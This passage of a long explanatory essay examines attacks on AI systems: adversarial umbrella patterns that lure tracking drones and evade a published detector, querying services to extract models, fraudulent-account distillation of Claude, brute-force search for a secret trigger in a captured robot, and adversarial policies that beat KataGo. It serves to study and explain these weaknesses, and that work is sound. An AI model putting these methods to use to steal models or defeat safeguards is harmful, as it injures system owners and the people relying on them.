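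Xie and colleagues designed the patterns with full knowledge of four openly available tracking models. They argue that an attacker could get the same knowledge of a commercial drone by buying one and reverse-engineering it. They didn't do this for the three commercial drones they tested, so those flights, ten per drone, tested whether patterns designed against the open models also work on other systems.

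| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m (net-gun range) in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

These rates are rough because each drone had only ten flights. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 percent. But even one success proves that the weakness exists in a product on sale.

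The study also reports a 100 percent success rate for the models whose details the researchers knew. In those tests an experimenter moved the drone along the ground by hand, and some of the starting distances were already within range of a net gun. Getting the drone to come within half a metre was more demanding. Patterns designed to keep working as the drone approached always achieved this, while the simpler ones never did.

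However, the more effective patterns transferred worst to other models. On a score that averages success over many video frames and thresholds, they reached 53.6 percent on the models they were designed for and 4.0 percent on the others. The simpler patterns scored 33.9 and 13.1 percent. The only umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had a simpler design that looks a little like a standing person. An attacker who wants the stronger effect would need a working copy of the drone's own software to train the pattern against.

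People might not notice the attack. In a survey of 200 Americans, only 5.9 percent found the pattern suspicious. One published automatic defence flagged the attack in 60.7 percent of cases, but this fell to 2.8 percent when the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it.

The umbrella affects only the distance at which the drone follows, so Xie goes too far in a statement from UC Irvine (2026) by saying the result shows how easy it may be to "seize control" of an autonomous drone. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, an article on Military.com, reports that the team chose the three models for their advanced technology and large market share. DJI confirmed that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, because it doesn't make its products for military purposes.

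The researchers could buy these drones and test umbrellas in private. An attacker facing a drone that isn't on sale would have to experiment in the field, where the operator could see the pattern each time an attempt failed.

### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers to queries. For simple models this can be a matter of school algebra. Suppose an online service estimates the probability *p* that a shape is a person from two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, using a logistic regression with unknown weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b*:

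ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The adversary sends three queries:

- With both measurements at 0, the service returns 0.12. The left side is about −2, so *b* = −2.
- With *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, it returns 0.50. The left side is 0, so *w*₁ = 2.
- With *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, it returns 0.27. The left side is about −1, so *w*₂ = 1.

The adversary now has the whole model and can predict its answer to every possible input.

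In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models on commercial services by querying them. They had trained these models in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims. Copying a logistic regression on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying decision trees on BigML took up to 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. Each copy matched the original on every input tested. If a service returned only the label, without the probability, copying could take up to 100 times as many queries but still worked for many kinds of model.

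Querying can also reveal the weights of a small neural network. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, recovered the weights of networks with one layer of ReLU neurons by looking for the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. For example, as *x* rises from 0 to 10, the output *y* of the three-neuron amber detector is flat until 2, rises until 3, falls until 4 and is then flat again. The three bends show where the neurons switch on, and the change in slope at each bend shows how much that neuron contributes. The adversary needs very precise values of *y* to do this. Someone who sees only whether the robot accepts a light as amber can find the limits 2.5 and 3.5, but not the neurons.

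Large language models are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered only the last layer, which turns *h* internal numbers into a score for each of the many thousands of tokens the model could produce next. If *h* were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, so collecting a third would add nothing new. The researchers could therefore work out *h* by counting how many lists they could collect before any further list was a mixture of earlier ones.

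The attack recovered the hidden dimension *h* of two small OpenAI models, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Recovering the entire last layer of both, up to a change of coordinates, cost under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the attack recovered *h*, and recovering the full layer was estimated to cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the method to detect some narrow layers just beneath the last one.

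This was the first time anyone had extracted exact internal details from such models, but those details help little in predicting the models' behaviour. The last layer only turns internal numbers into words, after earlier layers have determined how the model responds to a particular prompt.

### Distillation of Claude

Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its exact weights. They can instead use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges.

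| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for a single account to look ordinary. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed these queries with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

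Anthropic itself attributed the copying to particular companies. It competes with them and also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. It expresses high confidence in the attribution, citing network addresses, account data and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic doesn't report how much the copied answers improved the rival models, and its count can't include campaigns it failed to detect.

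### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original. Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100 percent accuracy but only 90 percent fidelity. A second copy that repeats every answer, including the ten mistakes, has 90 percent accuracy and 100 percent fidelity. A company that wants a good product would prefer the first copy, but an adversary looking for the original's mistakes needs the second.

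Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity on a particular data distribution from functional equivalence, which requires the same output for every possible input.

An adversary can make an accurate copy of a model with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.75 percent accurate on small photographs. Using 4,000 queries and a large supply of unlabelled images, they made a copy that was 93.29 percent accurate.

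Fidelity was harder to achieve. In another experiment, the researchers trained copies of a clothing classifier on its answers, under favourable conditions that included using the original's own training images. The copies agreed with the original on about 93 percent of ordinary test images, 67 percent of adversarial inputs and 60 percent of random noise inputs. Part of the disagreement came from chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. But when the researchers matched both to the original, agreement on adversarial inputs rose only to 74 percent.

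When a copy and its original disagree on a third of adversarial inputs, which are the inputs an adversary cares about most, many of the weaknesses found in the copy may not exist in the original, and the copy will lack some of the original's weaknesses.

Triggers are harder still to copy. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks give a non-zero output on at most one in *p*ᵏ of their possible inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input can take and *k* depends on the size of the network. In the worst case, an adversary who can only send queries needs about *p*ᵏ of them to find such an input. For the patrol robot, with ten colours and six positions, that is 10⁶ queries. For six pixels that can each take 256 values, it is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ queries, which would take roughly 8,900 years at 1,000 a second.

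Distillation is unlikely to copy such an exception by accident. The copy would normally learn a response to one rare phrase only if somebody happened to send that phrase. An imitation of the patrol robot trained on years of recorded patrols might follow the same route and raise the same alarms. But if none of the recordings included the right six lights, nothing in its training would teach it to stand down when it saw them.

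## What a captured or stolen copy adds

A stolen patrol robot has the secret exception because it carries the original software, whereas an imitation trained on the robot's recorded patrols would probably lack it. The thief has a working copy (a captured or stolen system that its new holder can run on inputs of their choice) and can use it to look for the exception in private.

### From one copy to a whole fleet

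The case for treating capture as a serious threat goes like this:

1. Someone who watches a system sees how it responds only to the inputs that the field supplies.
2. Someone who holds a working copy can run it on any input, reset it and try again, without the owner noticing.
3. The holder can therefore find rare behaviour that a watcher would miss.
4. Other units run the same software.
5. So one capture exposes the whole fleet.

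The argument assumes that watchers don't choose the inputs, that holders can run the copy freely, and that the units are alike. The first is true almost by definition, though watchers may by luck see the inputs they would have chosen. How well the other two hold varies a good deal from system to system.

Resetting the copy is useful because a robot has memory, so one test can affect the next. Moore's analysis of experiments on machines had to assume that no input makes part of a machine's behaviour permanently unreachable. A holder who saves the copy's memory before each test can undo any such change by restoring it afterwards. The holder can also set the clock or the patrol counter to any value. If the program made the robot stand down on every patrol after the 1,000th, the holder could find out by starting the copy at patrol 1,001, whereas a watcher would have to wait nearly three years.

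### Searching for the lights offline

Suppose the thief runs the robot's software on an ordinary computer that can test 10,000 light sequences a second. Testing all of them takes

10⁶ / 10⁴ = 100 seconds

and on average the right one turns up after about 50. This works even if the robot stores only a hash of the sequence, because its own software computes the hash of whatever lights it receives. The thief only has to notice which input makes it stand down.

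Even a thief who can't extract the software could shut the robot in a garage and test how it responds to coloured lights. The robot checks the last six lights each time it sees a new one, so every light after the sixth completes another sequence of six. With the colours in a suitable order, 1,000,005 lights include every possible sequence exactly once, which takes less than 12 days at one light a second.

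The advantage of speed shrinks quickly as the secret gets longer, because each extra light multiplies the work by ten.

| Lights in the sequence | Field trial (20 a day) | Online demonstration (10 a second) | Working copy (10,000 a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 137 years | 28 hours | 100 seconds |
| 12 | 137 million years | 3,200 years | 3.2 years |
| 20 | 14 million billion years | 320 billion years | 320 million years |

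Someone with the software can run it on many computers at once. A thousand computers would reduce the 3.2 years for twelve lights to about 28 hours, but twenty lights would still take them 320,000 years. So if the behaviour is rare enough and nothing in the software shows where to look, someone with a working copy is hardly better off than someone who can only watch the system.

### What the weights add to the search

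If a captured unit doesn't include the source code, a thief will find it somewhat harder to develop the product further. But this does little to stop a thief who wants to make the product fail, because they can use the weights to work out which way to change an input.

In the three-neuron network that recognises amber lights, a colour value of 3.4 makes *h*₁ 1.4, *h*₂ 0.4 and *h*₃ 0, so *y* is 0.6 and the robot accepts the light as amber. Between 3 and 4, *y* falls by 1 for each unit that *x* rises. The holder can work out that slope from the weights and see that raising *x* by slightly more than 0.1 will take *y* below 0.5, so the robot stops recognising the light. For an image with a million pixels, one calculation backwards through the network gives the slope for every pixel. An adversary who could only send queries would need about a million of them to measure the same slopes one at a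 time.

Slopes don't help with the hashed light sequence, because getting five lights right produces the same result as getting none right. They are most useful against the learned parts of a system, where the output usually changes gradually with the input.

### What a copy may lack

Papernot and colleagues compare an insider who has the model behind a network intrusion detector with an eavesdropper who sees only the network's traffic. They call the insider strictly stronger because both can attack at the same points and the insider knows more. This is right if the insider can also see the traffic. But a thief who has taken one robot away can't see what the other robots are doing now, and the stolen robot may be incomplete.

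A stolen copy may have lost its mission data. If the light sequence is in memory that empties when the power fails, the thief can test all million sequences, find nothing, and still not know whether the robot ever had an exception. Without the cryptographic keys, the thief can't pose as the control room, and software that waits for an authenticated command may not start.

The copy also has its own memory and random numbers, which differ from those of a robot on patrol. If each robot draws a new random seed every night, the copy reveals how robots choose their turns but not which turns they will make tonight.

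Tests on a copy can also mislead if they bypass the real sensors. The thief might feed the software a colour value of 3.45 and find that it counts as amber. On a foggy night, another robot's camera might measure a lamp of that colour as 3.55, which the software would reject. A careful thief would choose a lamp close to 3, in the middle of the accepted range. Such a margin is harder to leave when the attack depends on small details of an image.

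Owners usually notice when a robot disappears, though they can't see what the thief does with it. If someone copies the software from a server and leaves the original in place, the owner may not even learn of the theft.

### A limit on hiding what a program does

So far the copy's main advantage has been unlimited private queries. Its code can also reveal things that its answers don't, and no method of scrambling software prevents this for every program. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it is hard to understand but still does the same thing. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a "virtual black box". Whatever someone could efficiently work out from the scrambled code of a virtual black box, they could also work out by sending inputs to the program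 and reading the outputs.

Their proof starts with two programs:

1. Choose two secret random strings, α and β, each of, say, 128 bits.
2. Write a program C that outputs β if its input is α, and outputs zeros for any other input.
3. Write a program D that takes another program as its input and runs that program on α. If the result is β, D outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

Someone who can only send inputs to C and D will almost certainly see only zeros. They would have to guess α to get any other answer from C, and each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of being right. To get a 1 from D, they would have to write a program that happens to output β when its input is α. They wouldn't notice if someone replaced C with a program Z that always outputs zeros.

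Someone who holds copies of the two programs can give C to D as input. D runs C on α, gets β and outputs 1. If the holder has Z instead of C, D outputs 0. Scrambling can't prevent this, because a scrambled C must still turn α into β and a scrambled D must still check that its input does so. The holder can therefore distinguish C from Z without understanding the code of either program.

To get the same result with a single program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D and add an input that selects which of them runs. The holder splits the combined program by fixing that input, then gives one half to the other as input. If programs accept inputs only up to a fixed size, the scrambled C might be too big for D, so Barak and colleagues use a different D, which supplies α in encrypted form and helps the holder run C on it one small step at a time.

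They also construct programs that give away even more. Anyone with a working version of such a program, however scrambled, can efficiently reconstruct the entire original source code. Someone with only query access can't do much better than chance at guessing even one particular bit of it. That construction assumes one-way functions exist, as does the different D. But an efficient obfuscator would imply that one-way functions exist, so the proof that efficient general-purpose obfuscators are impossible needs no unproved assumption.

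This result does not show that a thief can extract the secrets of ordinary software. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and stress that other ways of making programs unintelligible may still be possible. The patrol robot resembles C because it does something unusual for one secret input, but it has nothing like D, which tests other programs for the same secret. If its designers stored only a hash of the light sequence and made the sequence long enough, they could in practice hide it even from someone who holds the code.

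Restricting obfuscation to simple programs doesn't avoid the problem. If factoring large numbers is hard, there are counterexamples to general-purpose obfuscation even among circuits with a fixed number of layers. A designer who wants to rely on obfuscation therefore has to argue that it works for their particular program.

Even a perfect virtual black box would not have stopped the 100-second search. By definition, it lets the holder run the program as often as they like, which is enough to find a secret with only a million possibilities.

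### Adversaries that see the target's internal state

How much white-box access helps against a learned system is partly an experimental question. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained programs to beat other programs at a football video game in which each player controls a team of eleven. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make a particular opponent, the target, do badly. It is usually trained by playing against the target many times while treating the target as a black box.

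The researchers trained four kinds of adversary against each of 20 targets:

| Adversary | What it sees besides the game |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | Nothing |
| Action and value | The probabilities of the target's next actions, and its estimate of how well it is doing |
| Latent | The activity of the last internal layer of the target's network |
| Full | All of the above |

The three adversaries with extra information learned faster and ended up stronger. The two that saw the network's internal activity did as well after 5 million steps of play as the black-box adversary did after 50 million. If the extra information had been useless, chance would have produced an advantage as large as the "action and value" adversary's about 0.6 percent of the time, and one as large as either of the other two's at most 0.002 percent of the time.

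Saving 45 million steps matters most to an attacker who has to pay for each query or worry about attracting attention. Someone with a working copy can play as many private games as their computers allow, so the higher final strength probably matters more to them.

These adversaries would also be hard to use in practice, because they saw the target's internal state at every moment of the match, not just during training. To use one against a robot on patrol, a thief would have to run the copy in parallel and feed it the same images the robot was seeing. The copy's internal activity would drift from the robot's as soon as their inputs differed.

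In a second experiment, an adversary that could read the internal activity of GPT-2, a small language model, was better at making it produce toxic text than one that could not. Both adversaries altered that activity directly, which an adversary cannot do to a robot it can only observe from outside.

Casper and colleagues expected white-box methods to favour defenders, because developers normally have a system's weights and attackers do not. An adversary who captures a copy has the weights too, although the developers may still have had more time to work with them.

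### KataGo

The most thorough evidence about what a working copy reveals comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. As the researchers point out, anyone who can run a copy of the program has this kind of access.

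The adversary played large numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used the copy to find what KataGo would do in each position instead of guessing. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

Training the first adversary took about 20 days on a single graphics processor, 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass couldn't affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

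They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attack still won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games. Against the unpatched program at 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack won 72 percent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 58 to 84 percent. More search makes KataGo harder to beat this way, but it is too slow to be a practical defence.

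The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, and it beats KataGo only by exploiting a situation that KataGo badly misevaluates.

This strongly supports the claim that a copy can reveal weaknesses that observation misses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Those people also had copies, since anyone can download the program, but they used it to practise and analyse games and weren't systematically trying to make it lose. A copy is useful to an adversary who is prepared to search it for weaknesses, and the search for the ring attack used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training.

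Once the computer had found the weakness, people could exploit it without using a computer. A team member who is an expert player studied the adversary's games, then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, after losing the opening game badly. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes his first win as the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game. By contrast, someone who knew the weakness could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win, although the versions and conditions differ, so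 the two handicaps aren't strictly comparable.

### Defences and renewed attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including training games that started with the ring attack already under way. These were a small share of all its training games, at first 0.08 percent. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win, and it lost all 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, about half as much as they had originally, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

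*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this contest with later versions of KataGo and with the researchers' own defences. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a less technical account of the same work, adds a result for one of the networks with deeper search.

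| KataGo version | Defence | Win rate of a newly trained adversary (positions KataGo examined per move) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Rule against passing too early | 95.7% (4,096) |
| May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | Positions from the newer attacks added | 56% (65,536) |
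| Researchers' own version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% (65,536) |

The attacks needed far less computing than the defences. The last adversary in the table used 26 percent as much computing as the version of KataGo it was attacking. A separate adversary, with no exposure to the earlier rounds, used less than 5 percent and won 81 percent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

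Training KataGo on known attacks worked against those attacks but failed to generalise, because rings have a huge number of variations in size, position and the stones inside them. KataGo also gets little practice with rings because they rarely arise when it plays itself. A human who has learned the idea finds the variants about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo seems to need separate practice for each.

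Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from making the expected recapture. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it was less effective when KataGo searched further.

During the nine rounds, three of the adversaries did poorly against the KataGo version they were supposed to beat. The final adversary later beat those same versions, so the three earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on an unpromising strategy. An attacker's win rate therefore gives only a lower bound on how badly a system can do. If ten searches of a captured robot find nothing, an eleventh may still succeed, so neither the owner nor the thief can rule out a weakness.

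Retraining has had limited success in other games as well. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simply retraining the victims in the strategy game StarCraft II did not defend them well against its attack. The victims' robustness collapsed when the attackers also retrained and the number of attackers changed.

Searches may also become faster. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for situations in which a game-playing program makes mistakes. Instead of training an adversary, it varies the situations and keeps a diverse collection of those that cause mistakes. The thesis describes this as faster than the KataGo attack and applicable to programs of any design.

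### How similar the other units have to be

An adversary who has found a flaw in one unit can use it against the others only if they share it. KataGo's developer has released networks from every stage of its training, and these give some idea of how similar two versions have to be for the same attack to work on both. An attack trained to beat the strongest 2022 network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack trained against the early network likewise failed against the later two.

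Settings can matter as well as weights. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes an adversary that won 91.5 percent of its games at 512 positions per move after passing on its first few turns. By default, KataGo won't pass in reply when that would end the game and give it the win. Changing that setting defeats the adversary. So a robot with identical software but different settings may not share the captured robot's weakness.

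Systems with different software can still share a flaw. The ring attack also works on at least five other strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The trained adversary won only 3.5 percent of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1 percent against Leela Zero, because it chose its moves as if they would play like KataGo. But human players who understood the attack could adapt it.

All these programs used convolutional networks, which process a board or image in small overlapping patches. To test whether this caused the vulnerability, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network. It was vulnerable too, according to *Vision transformer*, another page on the site. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from learning by self-play, which all the programs did.

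An adversary might therefore develop an attack on a freely available system and use it on a secret one, much as it would with a surrogate model. This weakens the case for treating capture as a special danger, since the adversary may not need the captured machine. The damage from a capture may also extend beyond the fleet to other products trained in a similar way.

### When every unit fails at once

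Shared flaws also change what a failure rate means. Suppose an operator has 100 patrol robots, and each fails on 1 percent of nights, independently of the others. The operator should expect about one failure a night and can keep a few guards on call. The chance that ten or more robots fail on the same night is less than one in 10 million.

If a thief learns the six lights from a stolen robot and passes them to accomplices at every depot, they can make all 100 robots stand down in the same minute. The operator could not have predicted this from its records, because the robots' ordinary failures were independent. A second robot at the gate covers for the first if their batteries fail at random, but it doesn't help here because both respond to the same lights.

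After an attack on one robot, the owner can study the recordings, correct the software flaw and send the update to the whole fleet. This is easier when every robot runs the same software. For the patrol robot, the fix could be as simple as a new light sequence, and the thief's copy would then be out of date.

The KataGo results support this reply more than the win rates suggest. After the developer's first round of defensive training, the original adversary lost every game in the test against the new network. Every later success came from researchers who could run the new version and train against it. An adversary with only an old copy could not have done that, and might have had to capture another unit after every update. But the flaw was still there for anyone who captured an updated unit, and the earlier attack gave them a head start.

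A fix also has to arrive in time. A company that loses a few parcels to a flaw in its delivery robots can update them and carry on, but an army that loses half its drones in an afternoon against an equally strong opponent may not get the chance to use the corrected version. Owners can act only once they know something is wrong. If a patrol robot disappears at the start of an eight-hour shift and nobody checks on it until the end, the thief has the sequence within two minutes of starting the search and most of the night to use it.

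## Captured drones and leaked code

The thief in the invented example has an undamaged robot and all its software. People who capture or copy real systems often have less. In one real case they had drone wreckage, in another a drone's onboard computer, in a third full control of a car's driver-assistance computer, and in a fourth the source code of an AI agent without its model. In the two military cases, most of the public evidence comes from one side of a war.

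### The Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times, 2026), Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that the drone had no human pilot. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and its software was supposed to pick the exact target there, most likely the propane tanks.

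The investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They found no antennas but did find Jetson Orin modules, small computers that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module from this attack was unencrypted. They could see stored images of the terrain, which helped the drone follow visual landmarks, and code that showed what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

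The evidence is stronger for the hardware than for the software. Times journalists photographed the modules in two of the drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times article, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

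The officials could have learned the types of target without understanding the neural network. A trained recogniser usually comes with a readable list of its possible answers, such as "propane tank" or "military truck". Anyone who finds the list knows what the drone looks for. The weights determine what it might mistake for a propane tank, and finding that out would mean testing it on many images.

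### Whether the code could have foretold the crash

Someone who had recovered an identical module the day before could have predicted that drones of this type would attack equipment at petrol stations. If the next drone carried the same terrain images, they could also have predicted roughly where it would fly.

The crash would have been much harder to predict. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round an apartment building, but not why. If its software had no obstacle avoidance, someone reading the code could have predicted that the drone would hit any building in its path, but would have needed its route and height to know which one. If the software did try to avoid obstacles, the outcome also depended on things outside the code.

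The wind is one of them. A fixed-wing drone can't stop or turn on the spot. If it flies at speed *v* and banks at an angle φ, it turns in a circle of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* × tan φ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Take an invented drone that flies at 20 metres per second and banks at 45 degrees, which gives a radius of about 41 metres. It flies straight at a long wall and begins its turn 50 metres away. In still air it misses the wall by 9 metres. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second, the quarter turn still takes about 3.2 seconds, during which the wind carries the drone 16 metres further, and it hits the wall. The code is the same on both flights.

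Someone with a working copy could find this problem in a simulator, but only if the simulation included enough wind and a building in the right place. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had been trained in virtual reality. The drone therefore crashed even though its developers seem to have had a simulator.

Observation alone was enough for some predictions. DroneXL cites the city's acting mayor as saying that Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. Anyone keeping count could have predicted more such attacks without seeing a module. The figure doesn't distinguish autonomous drones from piloted ones, but the difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to queue for petrol.

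The commander of the city's air defences told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. But a drone with no transmitter can't send its developers a recording of what went wrong. They would have to rely on news reports, other drones or spies, while Ukrainian investigators can examine whatever survives in the module. Whoever captures such a drone may therefore know more about its failures than its developers do.

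### Proving that nobody was in control

The Molniya investigators also had to determine whether a person had chosen the target. Legal limits on autonomous weapons would depend on being able to determine this. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, an essay for the website Lawfare, explains that this is difficult because an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely operated one, and sometimes the only difference is a software setting.

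As an example of a dispute, Kallenborn cites a 2021 United Nations report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have such technology.

Kallenborn proposes examining drones after use, and considers it strong evidence of autonomous operation if a drone seems to have no way of receiving remote input. A chip designed for AI isn't conclusive, because a drone may use it only to home in on a target that a human has already chosen, but the absence of such a chip is strong evidence that the drone lacks autonomous capabilities.

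| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No means of receiving commands | Nobody steered the drone in flight | Whether it chose a target or flew to a preset point |
| AI chip | The drone could analyse images on board | Whether a human chose the target |
| No AI chip | The drone probably couldn't recognise objects by sight | Whether it chose targets in a simpler way, such as homing in on radio signals |
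| Code for choosing targets | The drone could choose without a person | Whether that part of the code was active on this flight |

A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone was autonomous. Kramer notes that some pilots control drones through fibre-optic cables, so investigators also have to rule out a cable. DroneXL points out that a drone can fly to programmed coordinates using decades-old autopilot technology. Kallenborn's phrase "strong evidence" is therefore right for autonomous flight but too strong for autonomous choice of target.

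DroneXL also argues that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a Jetson. This doesn't quite follow, because the module also helped the Molniya navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. A drone could use the same computer to reach a fixed point without satellite signals and attack whatever was there. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The list of objects to attack seems better evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a fixed point would not need such a list.

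The code shows what the drone could do, which may differ from what it did on 6 July. An operator could in principle have switched off the search for propane tanks and given the drone a fixed point to hit. A flight log that recorded which object the software selected, and when, would largely settle whether this happened. Kallenborn lists flight logs, images and video among the things investigators may recover, but the published accounts of the Molniya don't mention a log.

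Another Russian drone, the V2U, shows why the chip alone is weak evidence of autonomy, since it would be present whether a human or the software picked the target. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the V2U contains a Jetson Orin and a two-way link over the mobile phone network. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Both reports could be right if Russia has built more than one version. DroneXL adds that on some V2U flights a human picked the target and the software handled only the final approach.

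CSIS also relies on how V2Us behaved in battle, including their independent choice of targets and use of visual markings to coordinate in groups. Such observations can fill a gap in the forensic evidence. For example, if a drone with no radio or cable changes course to follow a lorry that has just moved, investigators can tell without its code that it isn't flying to a preset point.

### The Hornet's "cybernetic sleep"

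The Hornet is an American-made attack drone with a wingspan of just over two metres. Ukraine uses it against Russian supply lines up to 150 kilometres behind the front. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance, which the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed itself.

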